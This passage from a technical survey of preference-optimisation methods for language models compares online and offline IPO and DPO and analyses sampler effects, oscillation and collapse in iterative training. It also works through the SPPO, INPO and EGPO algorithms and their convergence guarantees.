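The chosen τ also fits the theory poorly. At the exact equilibrium with τ = 1, no response's probability can fall below 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. A policy at this equilibrium that loses only 20.9% of its comparisons with the RL model must therefore have started from a model that lost at most 57%. In the similar experiment by Munos and colleagues, the starting model lost 99% of its comparisons with an RL-trained one. The online IPO policy had therefore probably moved much further than τ = 1 permits when log-probabilities are summed over tokens. Averaging them over tokens, as some IPO implementations do, would explain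 the larger shift.

Online IPO and online DPO performed similarly at small values of τ, but IPO's win rate against the RL model fell much faster at larger values. DPO did best at τ = 5 and IPO at τ = 1. This ratio is roughly the factor of four that the small-margin approximation predicts, although the values tested were too widely spaced to check it closely. Online IPO also needed more steps to reach its best performance when regularisation was stronger.

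Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow because it comes from one task and a 770-million-parameter policy. They propose a test on a conversational model with more than 100 billion parameters.

### Why fresh pairs help

The online versions of IPO and DPO also did much better than the offline versions in the same experiment. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the set-up strongly favours online training because the starting model could already write good summaries. The recorded comparisons were also based on Reddit posts, while the test used news.

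Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, applying the IPO loss to four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled every recorded pair as a stand-in for human judgement. Offline IPO trained directly on these labels. For online IPO, the researchers first trained a smaller judge on the same labels, then used it to compare the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information.

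Online IPO generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference policy, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. This gap in the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline runs had the benefit of tuning over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

Online training might do better simply because its data covers more kinds of response. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a fresh policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The pairs apparently have to be close to what the policy currently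 produces, but they need not come from its latest version.

Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. The final online policy, which had a high win rate, generated new offline pairs, but training the starting model on them barely raised its win rate. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the sampler, so the idealised analysis clearly fails here. This is probably because the loss only compares good responses with each other and does not directly make them more likely than the starting model's usual answers. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

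The ability to tell good responses from bad ones did not explain the difference either. Online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked fewer than half of the recorded pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. Using larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in quality only slowly.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response. Online training still did better on most tasks, but with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs matched it. How much the order matters therefore seems to depend on the loss. They did not use state-of-the-art models, and they used a model to stand in for human preferences.

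A judge trained on the recorded labels cannot contain more information than the labels do, so it is odd that using one helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations and found most support for the one that recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. On this explanation, a simple judge can be learned from fewer examples than a good policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies. The results of Tang and colleagues fit this explanation, because their separate judges classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size.

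*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to weak regularisation once a policy has moved far from the data. It reweights the recorded pairs to approximate pairs from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how the sampler's coverage changes during online DPO. It proves that any offline method sampling only from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to reach error ε, and it finds an exponential separation between such methods and online DPO with large enough batches. The analysis does not cover IPO.

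### How fresh the pairs have to be

Generating new responses after every update is slow. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) tested a **semi-online** compromise, in which the model that generates responses receives the latest weights only once every s updates. Its experiments used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on user requests, where a reward model ranked the responses.

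| Generator updated | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Semi-online training recovered nearly all of the benefit, consistent with the finding that slight shuffling does no harm. The mathematics results are especially useful because they do not depend on a learned judge. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used online reinforcement learning method, scored 58.1% and 75.2%, slightly below online DPO. Many machines can generate responses in parallel between weight updates. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopts semi-online DPO for protein design because it needs less computation and is easier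 to run.

The pairs can become too stale. On user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable, since 32 steps already covered all the training prompts. Online training also made the policy's next-token choices much less varied in mathematics, and a penalty meant to prevent this did not work reliably. With a fixed reference policy, responses sometimes became extremely short and performance fell. Updating the reference policy along with the generator reduced the problem, but the policy was then no longer tied to its starting point. The study covers one model and does not include IPO, so it supports semi-online sampling in general more than any particular schedule for the squared loss.

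Fresh sampling also cannot teach a policy about responses it almost never produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) identifies this as the main remaining constraint on online preference methods. If a policy writes a certain kind of good answer once in 10,000 attempts, it appears in about one pair in 5,000, so the judge has few chances to prefer it.

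## How the sampler changes the result over repeated rounds

Online preference training often proceeds in rounds. Each newly trained model generates the next round's pairs and sometimes also becomes the next reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He, Jordan and Yao, 2026) analyses what IPO learns from different samplers in one round, and what happens when each round's policy influences the next round.

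At IPO's exact optimum for a sampler μ, the log-ratio margin between two responses is the difference between their win rates against μ, divided by τ. The sampler therefore affects the result only through the win rates. This result assumes unlimited data and a separate logit for every response. The rankings below also assume a uniform reference policy. With any other reference policy, they describe which responses gain most relative to it.

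### Rankings after a single round

Suppose y₁ beats each of its two rivals 60% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ 95% of the time. Then y₁ is the Condorcet winner, but under a uniform sampler y₁ has a win rate of 0.567 and y₂ has 0.617, so IPO ranks y₂ first. If the sampler draws y₃ only 10% of the time and the other two equally often, the win rates become 0.555 for y₁ and 0.500 for y₂, so IPO ranks y₁ first.

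More generally, let y₁ beat each rival with probability 1/2 + m, and let y₂ beat y₃ with probability 1/2 + d. The difference between the win rates of y₁ and y₂ is then

m − μ(y₃) · d.

However rarely the sampler draws y₃, a small enough lead m makes this negative. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler covering all responses ranks the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences.

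A sampler chosen to suit the particular preferences can put the Condorcet winner back in first place. If the sampler draws that response almost every time, the response is mostly compared with itself and has a win rate near one half, while every rival has a win rate below one half. Adding a little uniform sampling covers the other responses without changing which one comes first. However, the developer must already know the winner to design this sampler. Sampling from the current policy helps only if that policy already favours the winner.

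Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there is a sampler against which every member of the Smith set has a higher win rate than every response outside it. One such sampler is the equilibrium of a reversed game, played within the Smith set, in which both players try to lose. Every member of the set wins at least half its comparisons with this sampler, while every response outside the set wins fewer than half. The ordinary equilibrium does not always work, because it can leave out a member of the Smith set that has a low win rate against it.

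For some preferences, no sampler produces a fully correct ranking. In this example, each entry is the probability that the judge prefers the row response to the column response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| y₂ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| y₃ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| y₄ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The majorities rank the responses in numerical order, with no cycle. IPO ranks y₁ above y₂ only if the sampler draws y₁ and y₂ together more than twice as often as y₃ and y₄, and it ranks y₃ above y₄ only if the sampler draws y₃ and y₄ together more than twice as often as y₁ and y₂, so no sampler can produce both rankings.

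The conflict disappears if preferences are **strongly transitive**, meaning that a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The higher-ranked response then has at least as high an average win rate under any sampler. The preferences in the table violate this condition because y₂ does better than y₁ against y₃. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it, because a higher score raises the chance of beating each opponent.

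DPO also depends on the sampler in general. Chen and colleagues prove that its optimum is the same under every sampler with full coverage if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Even under Bradley–Terry preferences, IPO's optimum varies with the sampler, but only in the size of the margins, not their order. DPO's invariance also requires a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation in which changing how often each pair appears can reverse the result.

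### Sampling more from favoured responses

Two good responses usually differ more in their win rates against other good responses than against bad ones, because both beat bad ones almost every time. Suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 1 and 0, and a bad one has a score of −4. If the sampler draws the bad response 90% of the time and each good one 5% of the time, the win rates of the good responses differ by 0.033. If it draws the bad response 10% of the time and each good one 45% of the time, they differ by 0.209. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the better response over the other good one by 1.4 in the first case and by 8.1 in the second.

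Chen and colleagues prove that moving probability towards higher-ranked responses widens the margin between two responses under three conditions. First, the preferences must be strongly transitive. Second, the change in sampling probability must never increase from one response to the next one down the ranking. Third, the better response's advantage must be concentrated against strong opponents, meaning that for every k, its advantage averaged over the k highest-ranked opponents is at least its average over all opponents. They show that this third condition holds among the good responses when there are only a few of them, sufficiently far apart in score, above a long tail of bad ones.

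Without the last condition, the effect can go the other way. Suppose three responses have scores of 4, 0 and −1. The lower two lose almost every comparison with the first, so those comparisons barely distinguish them. If the sampler changes from uniform to drawing the first response 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the margin between the lower two shrinks by about two thirds.

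### Feeding the policy back into the next round

The repeated process of Chen and colleagues has two mixing weights. In round t, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed distribution π₀:

μ_t(y) = λ · π_t(y) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y).

The round's reference policy is a geometric mixture that gives weight α to the current policy and 1 − α to the original reference. Training to the exact IPO optimum then gives

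π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ) / Z.

The reference never changes when α = 0 and is replaced by the latest policy each round when α = 1. The sampler never changes when λ = 0 and draws every response from the current policy when λ = 1. Setting both to zero repeats ordinary offline IPO and produces the same policy every round.

If the process settles and α is below 1, then π_{t+1} equals π_t, and rearranging the equation gives

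π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/((1 − α)τ)) / Z.

With λ = 1, the fixed point is the regularised equilibrium of the preference game at strength (1 − α)τ. Letting the reference follow the policy therefore weakens the regularisation at the fixed point. At α = 0.9, for example, the effective strength is a tenth of τ.

### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

This example uses the same judge as before, who prefers a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% and c to a 60%. The reference policy, π₀ and the starting policy are all uniform, with τ = 0.05 and α = 0. The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c after each round.

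| Round | All responses fresh, λ = 1 | Half fresh, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.00, 0.86 | 0.52, 0.00, 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.02, 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.00, 0.82 | 0.52, 0.02, 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.07, 0.44, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.02, 0.46 |

With fully fresh sampling, the policy first moves towards a because a does best against the uniform sampler. In the second round, the opponents are mostly a, so the policy moves to c, which beats a. Next it moves towards b, which beats c, and then back to a. After round 4, the policy gives answer a 95% of the time, and a rival that always answers c would beat it in 59% of comparisons.

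The regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.05 has probabilities of about 0.30, 0.11 and 0.58. Training that started exactly there would stay there, but a small deviation grows by about 69% each round. At τ = 0.1, a small deviation from the corresponding equilibrium shrinks by about 7% each round, so the policy spirals slowly inwards.

For a symmetric cycle, in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + m, Chen and colleagues derive the condition for oscillation. They assume that π_ref and π₀ are uniform, which makes the uniform policy a fixed point. Each round rotates a small deviation around this point and multiplies its size by

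√(α² + m²λ²/(3τ²)).

If this factor is above 1, the policy keeps oscillating instead of converging. The factor increases with a larger lead m, more fresh sampling, a smaller τ or a reference that follows the policy more closely. In the three-voter cycle, where m = 1/6, fully fresh sampling with a fixed reference causes oscillation when τ is below about 0.096. If α = 1 and any of the sampling is fresh, the factor is above 1 for every τ.

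### Collapse when preferences are consistent

Strongly transitive preferences cause a different problem. Suppose there are only two responses, the judge prefers y₁ 60% of the time, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1. The two responses' win rates always differ by 0.1, so each round multiplies the previous log-odds of y₁ by α and adds 1.

| Weight α on the current policy in the reference | Final probability of y₁ |
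|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 100% |

A modest preference can therefore remove nearly all variety, because each round rewards the same advantage. Chen and colleagues prove in general that, for α = 1, the policy converges to always giving the top response if every response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. After some point, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, falls every round and approaches zero. If α is below 1, the original reference keeps every probability above zero, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to always giving a single answer as (1 − α)τ shrinks.

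A more varied reference policy or fixed sampler would not prevent this collapse. When α = 1, the reference's influence fades over the rounds, and otherwise weak regularisation leaves it with little influence. The collapse is harmful when users need varied answers, or when the top response ranks first because of the judge's error.

Chen and colleagues also name fresh sampling as a cause of collapse, because their bound on concentration contains λ. The update gives less support for this, because the sampler changes only the difference in win rates, which is never more than 1, whereas dividing that difference by τ and 1 − α can magnify it without limit. With two responses, λ has no effect, and at α = 1 the policy collapses even if every pair comes from a fixed sampler.

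*TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises a related concern about iterative DPO, which typically uses each trained policy as the next reference. If noisy labels distort one policy, the distortion passes into the next round's objective and may grow. In the two-response example, a one-off error in the log-odds is multiplied by α each round, so it shrinks if α < 1 but never fades if α = 1.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

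Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the process converges from any starting policy that covers every response, for any preferences:

α + λ · ‖A‖/(2τ) < 1.

Here A is the table of preference probabilities with 1/2 subtracted from every entry, and ‖A‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Under this condition, each round brings any two policies closer together, so they approach the same fixed point.

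For the running example, ‖A‖ is 0.42, so fully fresh sampling with a fixed reference is guaranteed to converge when τ is above 0.21. This condition is conservative, because small deviations near the equilibrium shrink when τ is above about 0.093. ‖A‖ also grows with the strength of perfectly consistent preferences, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the scale of the cycling.

The bound for unknown preferences is ‖A‖ ≤ (K − 1)/2, where K is the number of possible responses. This makes the required τ proportional to K, so the bound is useless for a language model. A better bound holds when each response has a clear preference relation with only a few others, but there is little reason to expect this of arbitrary text.

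The dependence on K disappears if we measure the distance between two policies by R, the largest difference between their margins on any pair of responses. The probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses then differ by at most R/4, so the difference between any two win rates changes by at most R/2. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most α + λ/(2τ). With a fixed reference and fully fresh sampling, any τ above 1/2 guarantees convergence, however many responses there are. The best τ values reported earlier for summed log-probabilities were far smaller, so this guarantee doesn't cover typical training either.

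### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with at least four responses and selected four responses to each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in ratings for that quality to get a preference probability. The preferences can form cycles because different pairs can be compared on different qualities.

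Only 118 of the resulting tables, or 1.6%, contained a cycle, while 4,924 were strongly transitive. The researchers excluded the rest. For each remaining table, they computed 3,000 rounds of the exact update from a uniform start. The ratings came from people, but the researchers did not train a language model, and nobody directly compared the pairs.

On the cyclic tables, the policy's average variation over time rose with α and 1/τ, as the theory predicts. In one example with α = 0.45, λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.0625, the policy was still oscillating after 100 rounds. The size of the oscillations differed greatly between tables, so a setting that is unstable for one prompt may be stable for another.

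On the strongly transitive tables, a larger α or a smaller τ drove the final entropy close to zero. When the researchers varied λ separately, more fresh sampling slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to their general warning about fresh sampling. The other patterns held when they replaced the exact probabilities in their example tables with estimates from five simulated verdicts per pair, but the timing of collapse and the size of strong oscillations varied considerably between runs.

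DPO behaves similarly. For the symmetric cycle, the factor by which deviations grow becomes

√(α² + 16m²λ²/(3τ²)),

which is IPO's factor with τ/4 in place of τ. DPO therefore starts to oscillate at a nominal τ four times as large, the same ratio that separates the two losses when margins are small. It also collapses under strictly transitive preferences when α = 1. In the simulations, τ and λ had much more influence on DPO's oscillations than α did.

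The convergence condition for DPO is much stricter than the one for IPO because it contains the square of the smallest probability that the sampler can give to any response, and for a language model that probability is practically zero. This strictness is a limitation of the proof and does not show that DPO training usually diverges.

### Small steps towards the same equilibrium

These oscillations are consistent with the result of Calandriello and colleagues that online IPO is stationary exactly at the regularised equilibrium. The repeated process with α = 0 and λ = 1 has the same fixed point, but whether training converges to it depends on the size of the updates. A full round moves the policy all the way to the best reply to its current opponent, which is the policy itself before the update. The move also changes the opponent, so the reply is then out of date.

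Online IPO usually takes one gradient step before drawing new pairs. If each response has its own logit and the steps are small enough, the policy spirals in towards a nearby equilibrium for any positive τ. The preference part of the update only rotates the policy around the equilibrium, while the regularisation pulls it inwards. Larger steps overshoot during the rotation, and if τ is small, the regularisation is too weak to correct the overshoot.

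A developer who trains in rounds can also take smaller steps by raising α and τ together. In the running example, α = 0.9 and τ = 0.5 give an effective strength of (1 − 0.9) · 0.5 = 0.05. The equilibrium is the same one that the full rounds failed to reach, but small deviations from it now shrink by about 8% a round. Raising α to 0.9 while leaving τ at 0.05 would make the instability worse, because it reduces the effective strength to 0.005. Chen and colleagues' advice to keep the reference close to a fixed model applies when τ stays the same.

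Mixing older responses into the sampler also stabilises training, but it changes the final policy. In the table of rounds above, half-fresh sampling settles within a few rounds at 0.52, 0.02 and 0.46, well away from the equilibrium. A rival that always answers c beats this policy 55% of the time, but beats the equilibrium policy only 52% of the time. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD has a similar trade-off because it blends the reference policy into the sampler.

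Real training uses small learning rates and stops early, which also shortens the steps, so a language model may remain stable at values of τ for which the exact process oscillates. But stopping early does not prevent gradual collapse if every round uses the latest policy as its reference, because small gains for the same response accumulate.

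## Squared-loss algorithms with convergence guarantees

Training in rounds is more stable when each round moves the policy only part of the way towards its best reply. One family of algorithms builds this restraint into the update. With a step size η, the new policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · p(y ≻ ν)) / Z,

where ν is the opponent. This is a form of mirror descent. It matches the repeated process of the previous section if α = 1 − ητ and each round uses a regularisation strength of 1/η. If the policy settles and ν is the same policy, the equation reduces to the condition for the regularised equilibrium at strength τ. The step size therefore affects speed and stability but not the equilibrium itself.

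Nash-MD uses this update with a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent. The algorithms below use other opponents. Computing Z or the win rate of every response is infeasible for a language model, so each of these algorithms replaces the exact update with a squared loss on sampled responses.

### SPPO: one response at a time

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, set τ to zero and use the current policy as the opponent. Their method, **SPPO**, fits the change in a single response's log-probability to that response's estimated win rate p̂:

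SPPO loss = average over y from π_t of ( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (p̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )².

The exact update would subtract log Z instead of η/2. Because a policy's win rate against itself is ½, η/2 approximates log Z well when η is small, but the experiments used η = 1,000. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two responses and the judge always prefers the first. The first response has a win rate of 0.75, so the loss sets a target 250 above its current log-probability. But a probability of one half can only double, which raises its log by 0.69. Training with such a large η must therefore stop far from the minimum of the loss, as IPO training does at very small τ.

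To estimate win rates, SPPO samples n responses to each prompt and compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 judge calls. Wu and colleagues used five responses, or ten pairs, and trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They also tried estimating the win rates of these two responses by comparing them only with each other. After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.3%, almost the same as the 28.5% it reached when all five responses were used for the estimates.

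The SPPO loss penalises the model when both responses in a pair become less likely together, whereas IPO allows this. Wu and colleagues consider the penalty an important advantage when each prompt has only one pair. The evidence is mixed, since Cal-DPO also sets a separate target for each response's log-ratio but did worse than IPO in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

The convergence theorem for SPPO bounds the duality gap of the average of all the policies produced during training. With exact updates and η proportional to 1/√T, this gap is of order 1/√T after T rounds. The experiments used three rounds and η = 1,000, which is far from these conditions.

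Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open instruction-tuned model, and used about 20,000 prompts per round, with the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model PairRM as the judge. SPPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.11% to 28.53%. Their own iterative DPO runs peaked at 24.23%. Iterative IPO reached 23.78% after one round, then fell to 20.06% after three, while its average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Their text gives IPO's win rate as 25.45%, but no IPO entry in their results table is that high. PairRM rated the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's bias towards long responses.

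### INPO: a mirror-descent step as a pairwise loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the reference policy and remove the need to estimate win rates. Their method, **INPO**, also plays against the current policy. Its update solves an IPO problem in which the sampler is π_t, the regularisation strength is 1/η, and the reference is a geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref. The derivation of IPO therefore carries over, and the loss is

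INPO loss = average over judged pairs from π_t of ( h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²,

h_t(y_w, y_l) = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − (1 − ητ) · log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)] − ητ · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)].

The mixture's normalising constant cancels in h_t, so INPO needs only the probabilities that π_t and π_ref assign to the two responses, whereas Nash-MD has to sample opponents from such a mixture. In theory, one preference judgement per pair is enough, because the compared responses and the opponents come from the same distribution.

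In practice, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt, ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. The tournament takes 11 judge calls, while comparing every pair would take 28. The best and worst responses are not independent draws from π_t, so the proof that single verdicts can replace win rates does not cover the method as they ran it.

Zhang and colleagues prove one guarantee for the average policy and another for the last one. With exact updates and η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, the KL divergence of the last policy from the equilibrium, KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T), is at most

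32 · max(Bτ, 1)² / (τ²(T + 1)),

where B is an assumed limit on how far any response's log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] can move from zero during training. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* objects that nobody had verified this assumption. For exact updates that start at the reference policy, a short argument settles the matter. Each step multiplies the spread between the largest and smallest log-ratios by 1 − ητ and then adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ. The log-ratios cannot all be positive or all be negative, so B is at most 1/τ and the maximum in the bound is 1.

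The bound is then four times the one for Nash-MD. At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes 320,000 exact steps. The experiments used three rounds, each with many gradient updates, so the theorem does not show that the trained models were close to an equilibrium.

The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and used about 20,000 new prompts in each round. An 8-billion-parameter preference model judged the pairs. Arena-Hard, in the last column, contains 500 technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to them with those of an earlier GPT-4.

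| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO with τ = 0 | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO's 42.6% is not comparable with the 28.53% that Wu and colleagues reported for SPPO, because the starting models and judges were different. SPPO's 32.8% in this table is the fairer comparison. The equilibrium is unlikely to explain the difference, because INPO with τ = 0 aims at the same update as SPPO and still scored almost nine points higher. That gap must come from how the two losses fit the update, how the researchers chose the pairs, or how they tuned the runs.

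INPO still outperformed iterative DPO, 37.6% to 28.3%, when a Bradley–Terry reward model replaced the preference model as the judge, so general preferences do not explain all of its gain over DPO.

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates win rates against the current policy and fits them with a logistic loss instead of a squared one. Its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss, so Zhang and colleagues describe it as an online version of DPO.

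### EGPO: looking ahead before the step

SPPO and INPO both improve the policy against its current version, which the update immediately makes out of date. **Extragradient preference optimisation** (EGPO) first takes a trial step to predict where the policy is heading. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the predicted policy:

look-ahead: π_{t+½}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · p(y ≻ π_t)) / Z,

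update: π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · p(y ≻ π_{t+½})) / Z'.

The earlier example shows the effect, with a judge that prefers response a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% and c to a 60%. Suppose the policy and the reference are uniform and η = 5. The look-ahead gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, favouring a because it does best against a uniform opponent. c gains against this new opponent because it beats a, so the real step gives 0.44, 0.15 and 0.41. This is closer to the equilibrium of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.58 at τ = 0.05.

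The look-ahead counteracts the rotation that makes ordinary mirror descent unstable. Consider a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + m, and let w = ηm/√3. If the reference policy is uniform, one ordinary step multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by

√((1 − ητ)² + w²),

whereas an EGPO step multiplies it by

√((1 − ητ − w²)² + w²(1 − ητ)²).

If each response always beats the next, with τ = 0.01 and η = 1, the deviation grows by about 3% with each ordinary step and shrinks by about 5% with each EGPO step. EGPO loses this advantage if the steps are too large, because its prediction then overshoots as well.

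### Separate distributions for pairs and opponents

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* turns both steps into gradient steps on a generalised IPO loss, which draws the pairs from μ and the opponents from a separate distribution ν:

L(π; μ, ν) = average over y, y' from μ of ( h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ ν) − p(y' ≻ ν)]/τ )².

The gradient treats both distributions, μ and ν, as fixed. In the look-ahead step ν is π_t, and in the real step it is π_{t+½}. In both steps μ is uniform over all responses.

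Uniform pairs make a single gradient step equal to an exact mirror-descent step. Let K be the number of possible responses, each with its own logit, and let u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The gradient with respect to the logit of y is then

(4/K) · (u(y) − p(y ≻ ν)/τ),

plus a constant shared by all the logits, which does not affect the policy. A gradient step of size ητK/4 changes u(y) to (1 − ητ) · u(y) + η · p(y ≻ ν), again up to a shared constant. This is exactly the mirror-descent update. INPO, in contrast, has to minimise its loss almost completely in every round to follow the theory, and any error carries over into the next round.

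If the pairs came from the current policy instead, the gradient for each logit would be proportional to that response's probability, so the logit of a one-in-a-million response would hardly move. This version of online IPO has the right stationary point but can approach it very slowly. In simulations with ten responses and exact gradients, it did not converge at a linear rate.

The separate distributions also rule out IPO's shortcut of using one verdict per pair. Suppose the policy in the example almost always answers c, while the pairs are uniform. Training on those verdicts would, on average, move the policy toward the difference between the uniform win rates of a and b, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. But a beats c 40% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, so the correct difference is close to −0.20 and the shortcut would push the policy in the wrong direction.

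EGPO therefore draws a third response, y'', from ν and asks the judge to compare it with both y and y'. The regression target becomes

[I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')]/τ,

where each I is 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The target is 1/τ, 0 or −1/τ. Averaged over the verdicts and over y'', it equals the correct target for that pair, so the expected gradient is correct too. The price is two judge calls per pair. Each EGPO update also needs two gradient steps, so an update with one pair in each step takes four judge calls, compared with one for ordinary online IPO.

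### The linear rate and its noise floor

With exact win rates, EGPO converges linearly, meaning that each step reduces a bound on the error by a constant factor. The theorem also covers estimated win rates, assuming that the errors are independent, average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance s². If η is at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), then after T updates

average of KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_0) + 4s² · log(3K)/τ.

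The first term shrinks towards zero. The second is a noise floor that does not fall with more training.

With ten responses and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step size is 0.047, and reducing the first term a hundredfold takes about 970 updates. If the algorithm estimates each win rate from n verdicts, s² is at most 1/(4n) and the noise floor is about 34/n. Lowering the floor to 0.01 would take 3,400 verdicts per response at every step. A smaller step size should also help by averaging the noise over more updates, but the bound does not show this.

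As stated, the condition on η makes the theorem useless for language models, because K is extremely large. The condition depends on K only because the proof bounds a weighted average of preference probabilities by K, when such an average cannot exceed 1. With a bound of 1, any step size up to 1/(τ + 3) works, however many responses there are, and the ten-response example takes about 140 updates instead of 970.

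Other requirements are harder to remove. The proof assumes that every response has its own logit and that every response's win rate is estimated at each step. It also assumes that response pairs are sampled uniformly, but a uniform draw from all possible token sequences would almost always be nonsense. In the language-model experiments, the researchers approximated uniform sampling by drawing each token from the current policy's ten most likely options at a temperature of 2, which flattens their probabilities. The resulting samples are more varied than normal ones but still depend heavily on the current policy, so the linear rate does not carry over to these experiments.

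EGPO can also approximate the equilibrium of the unregularised game. If the reference policy is uniform, the win rates are exact and τ = ε/(4 log K), the last policy's duality gap is below ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, so this result applies less directly to fine-tuning.

### The average policy or the last one

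A developer who deployed the average policy would also have to choose one of the stored policies at random for each response, because averaging the models' weights would produce a different policy. Guarantees for the last iterate make this unnecessary.

The table includes two further methods for comparison. Magnetic preference optimisation pulls each step towards a "magnet" policy. Optimistic mirror descent predicts the next opponent from the previous step's win rates, which avoids the extra judge calls that a look-ahead needs. Most of the rates come from the summary in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. All the rates assume exact updates and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

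| Algorithm | Policy covered | Error in the regularised game after T steps | Steps to a gap of ε without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | No rate given | 1/ε² |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Average | No rate given | 1/ε |
| Nash-MD | Last | 1/T | No rate given |
| INPO | Last | 1/T | No rate given |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Last | 1/(1 + ητ)^T | Converges, no rate given |
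| EGPO | Last | (1 − ητ)^T | 1/ε |

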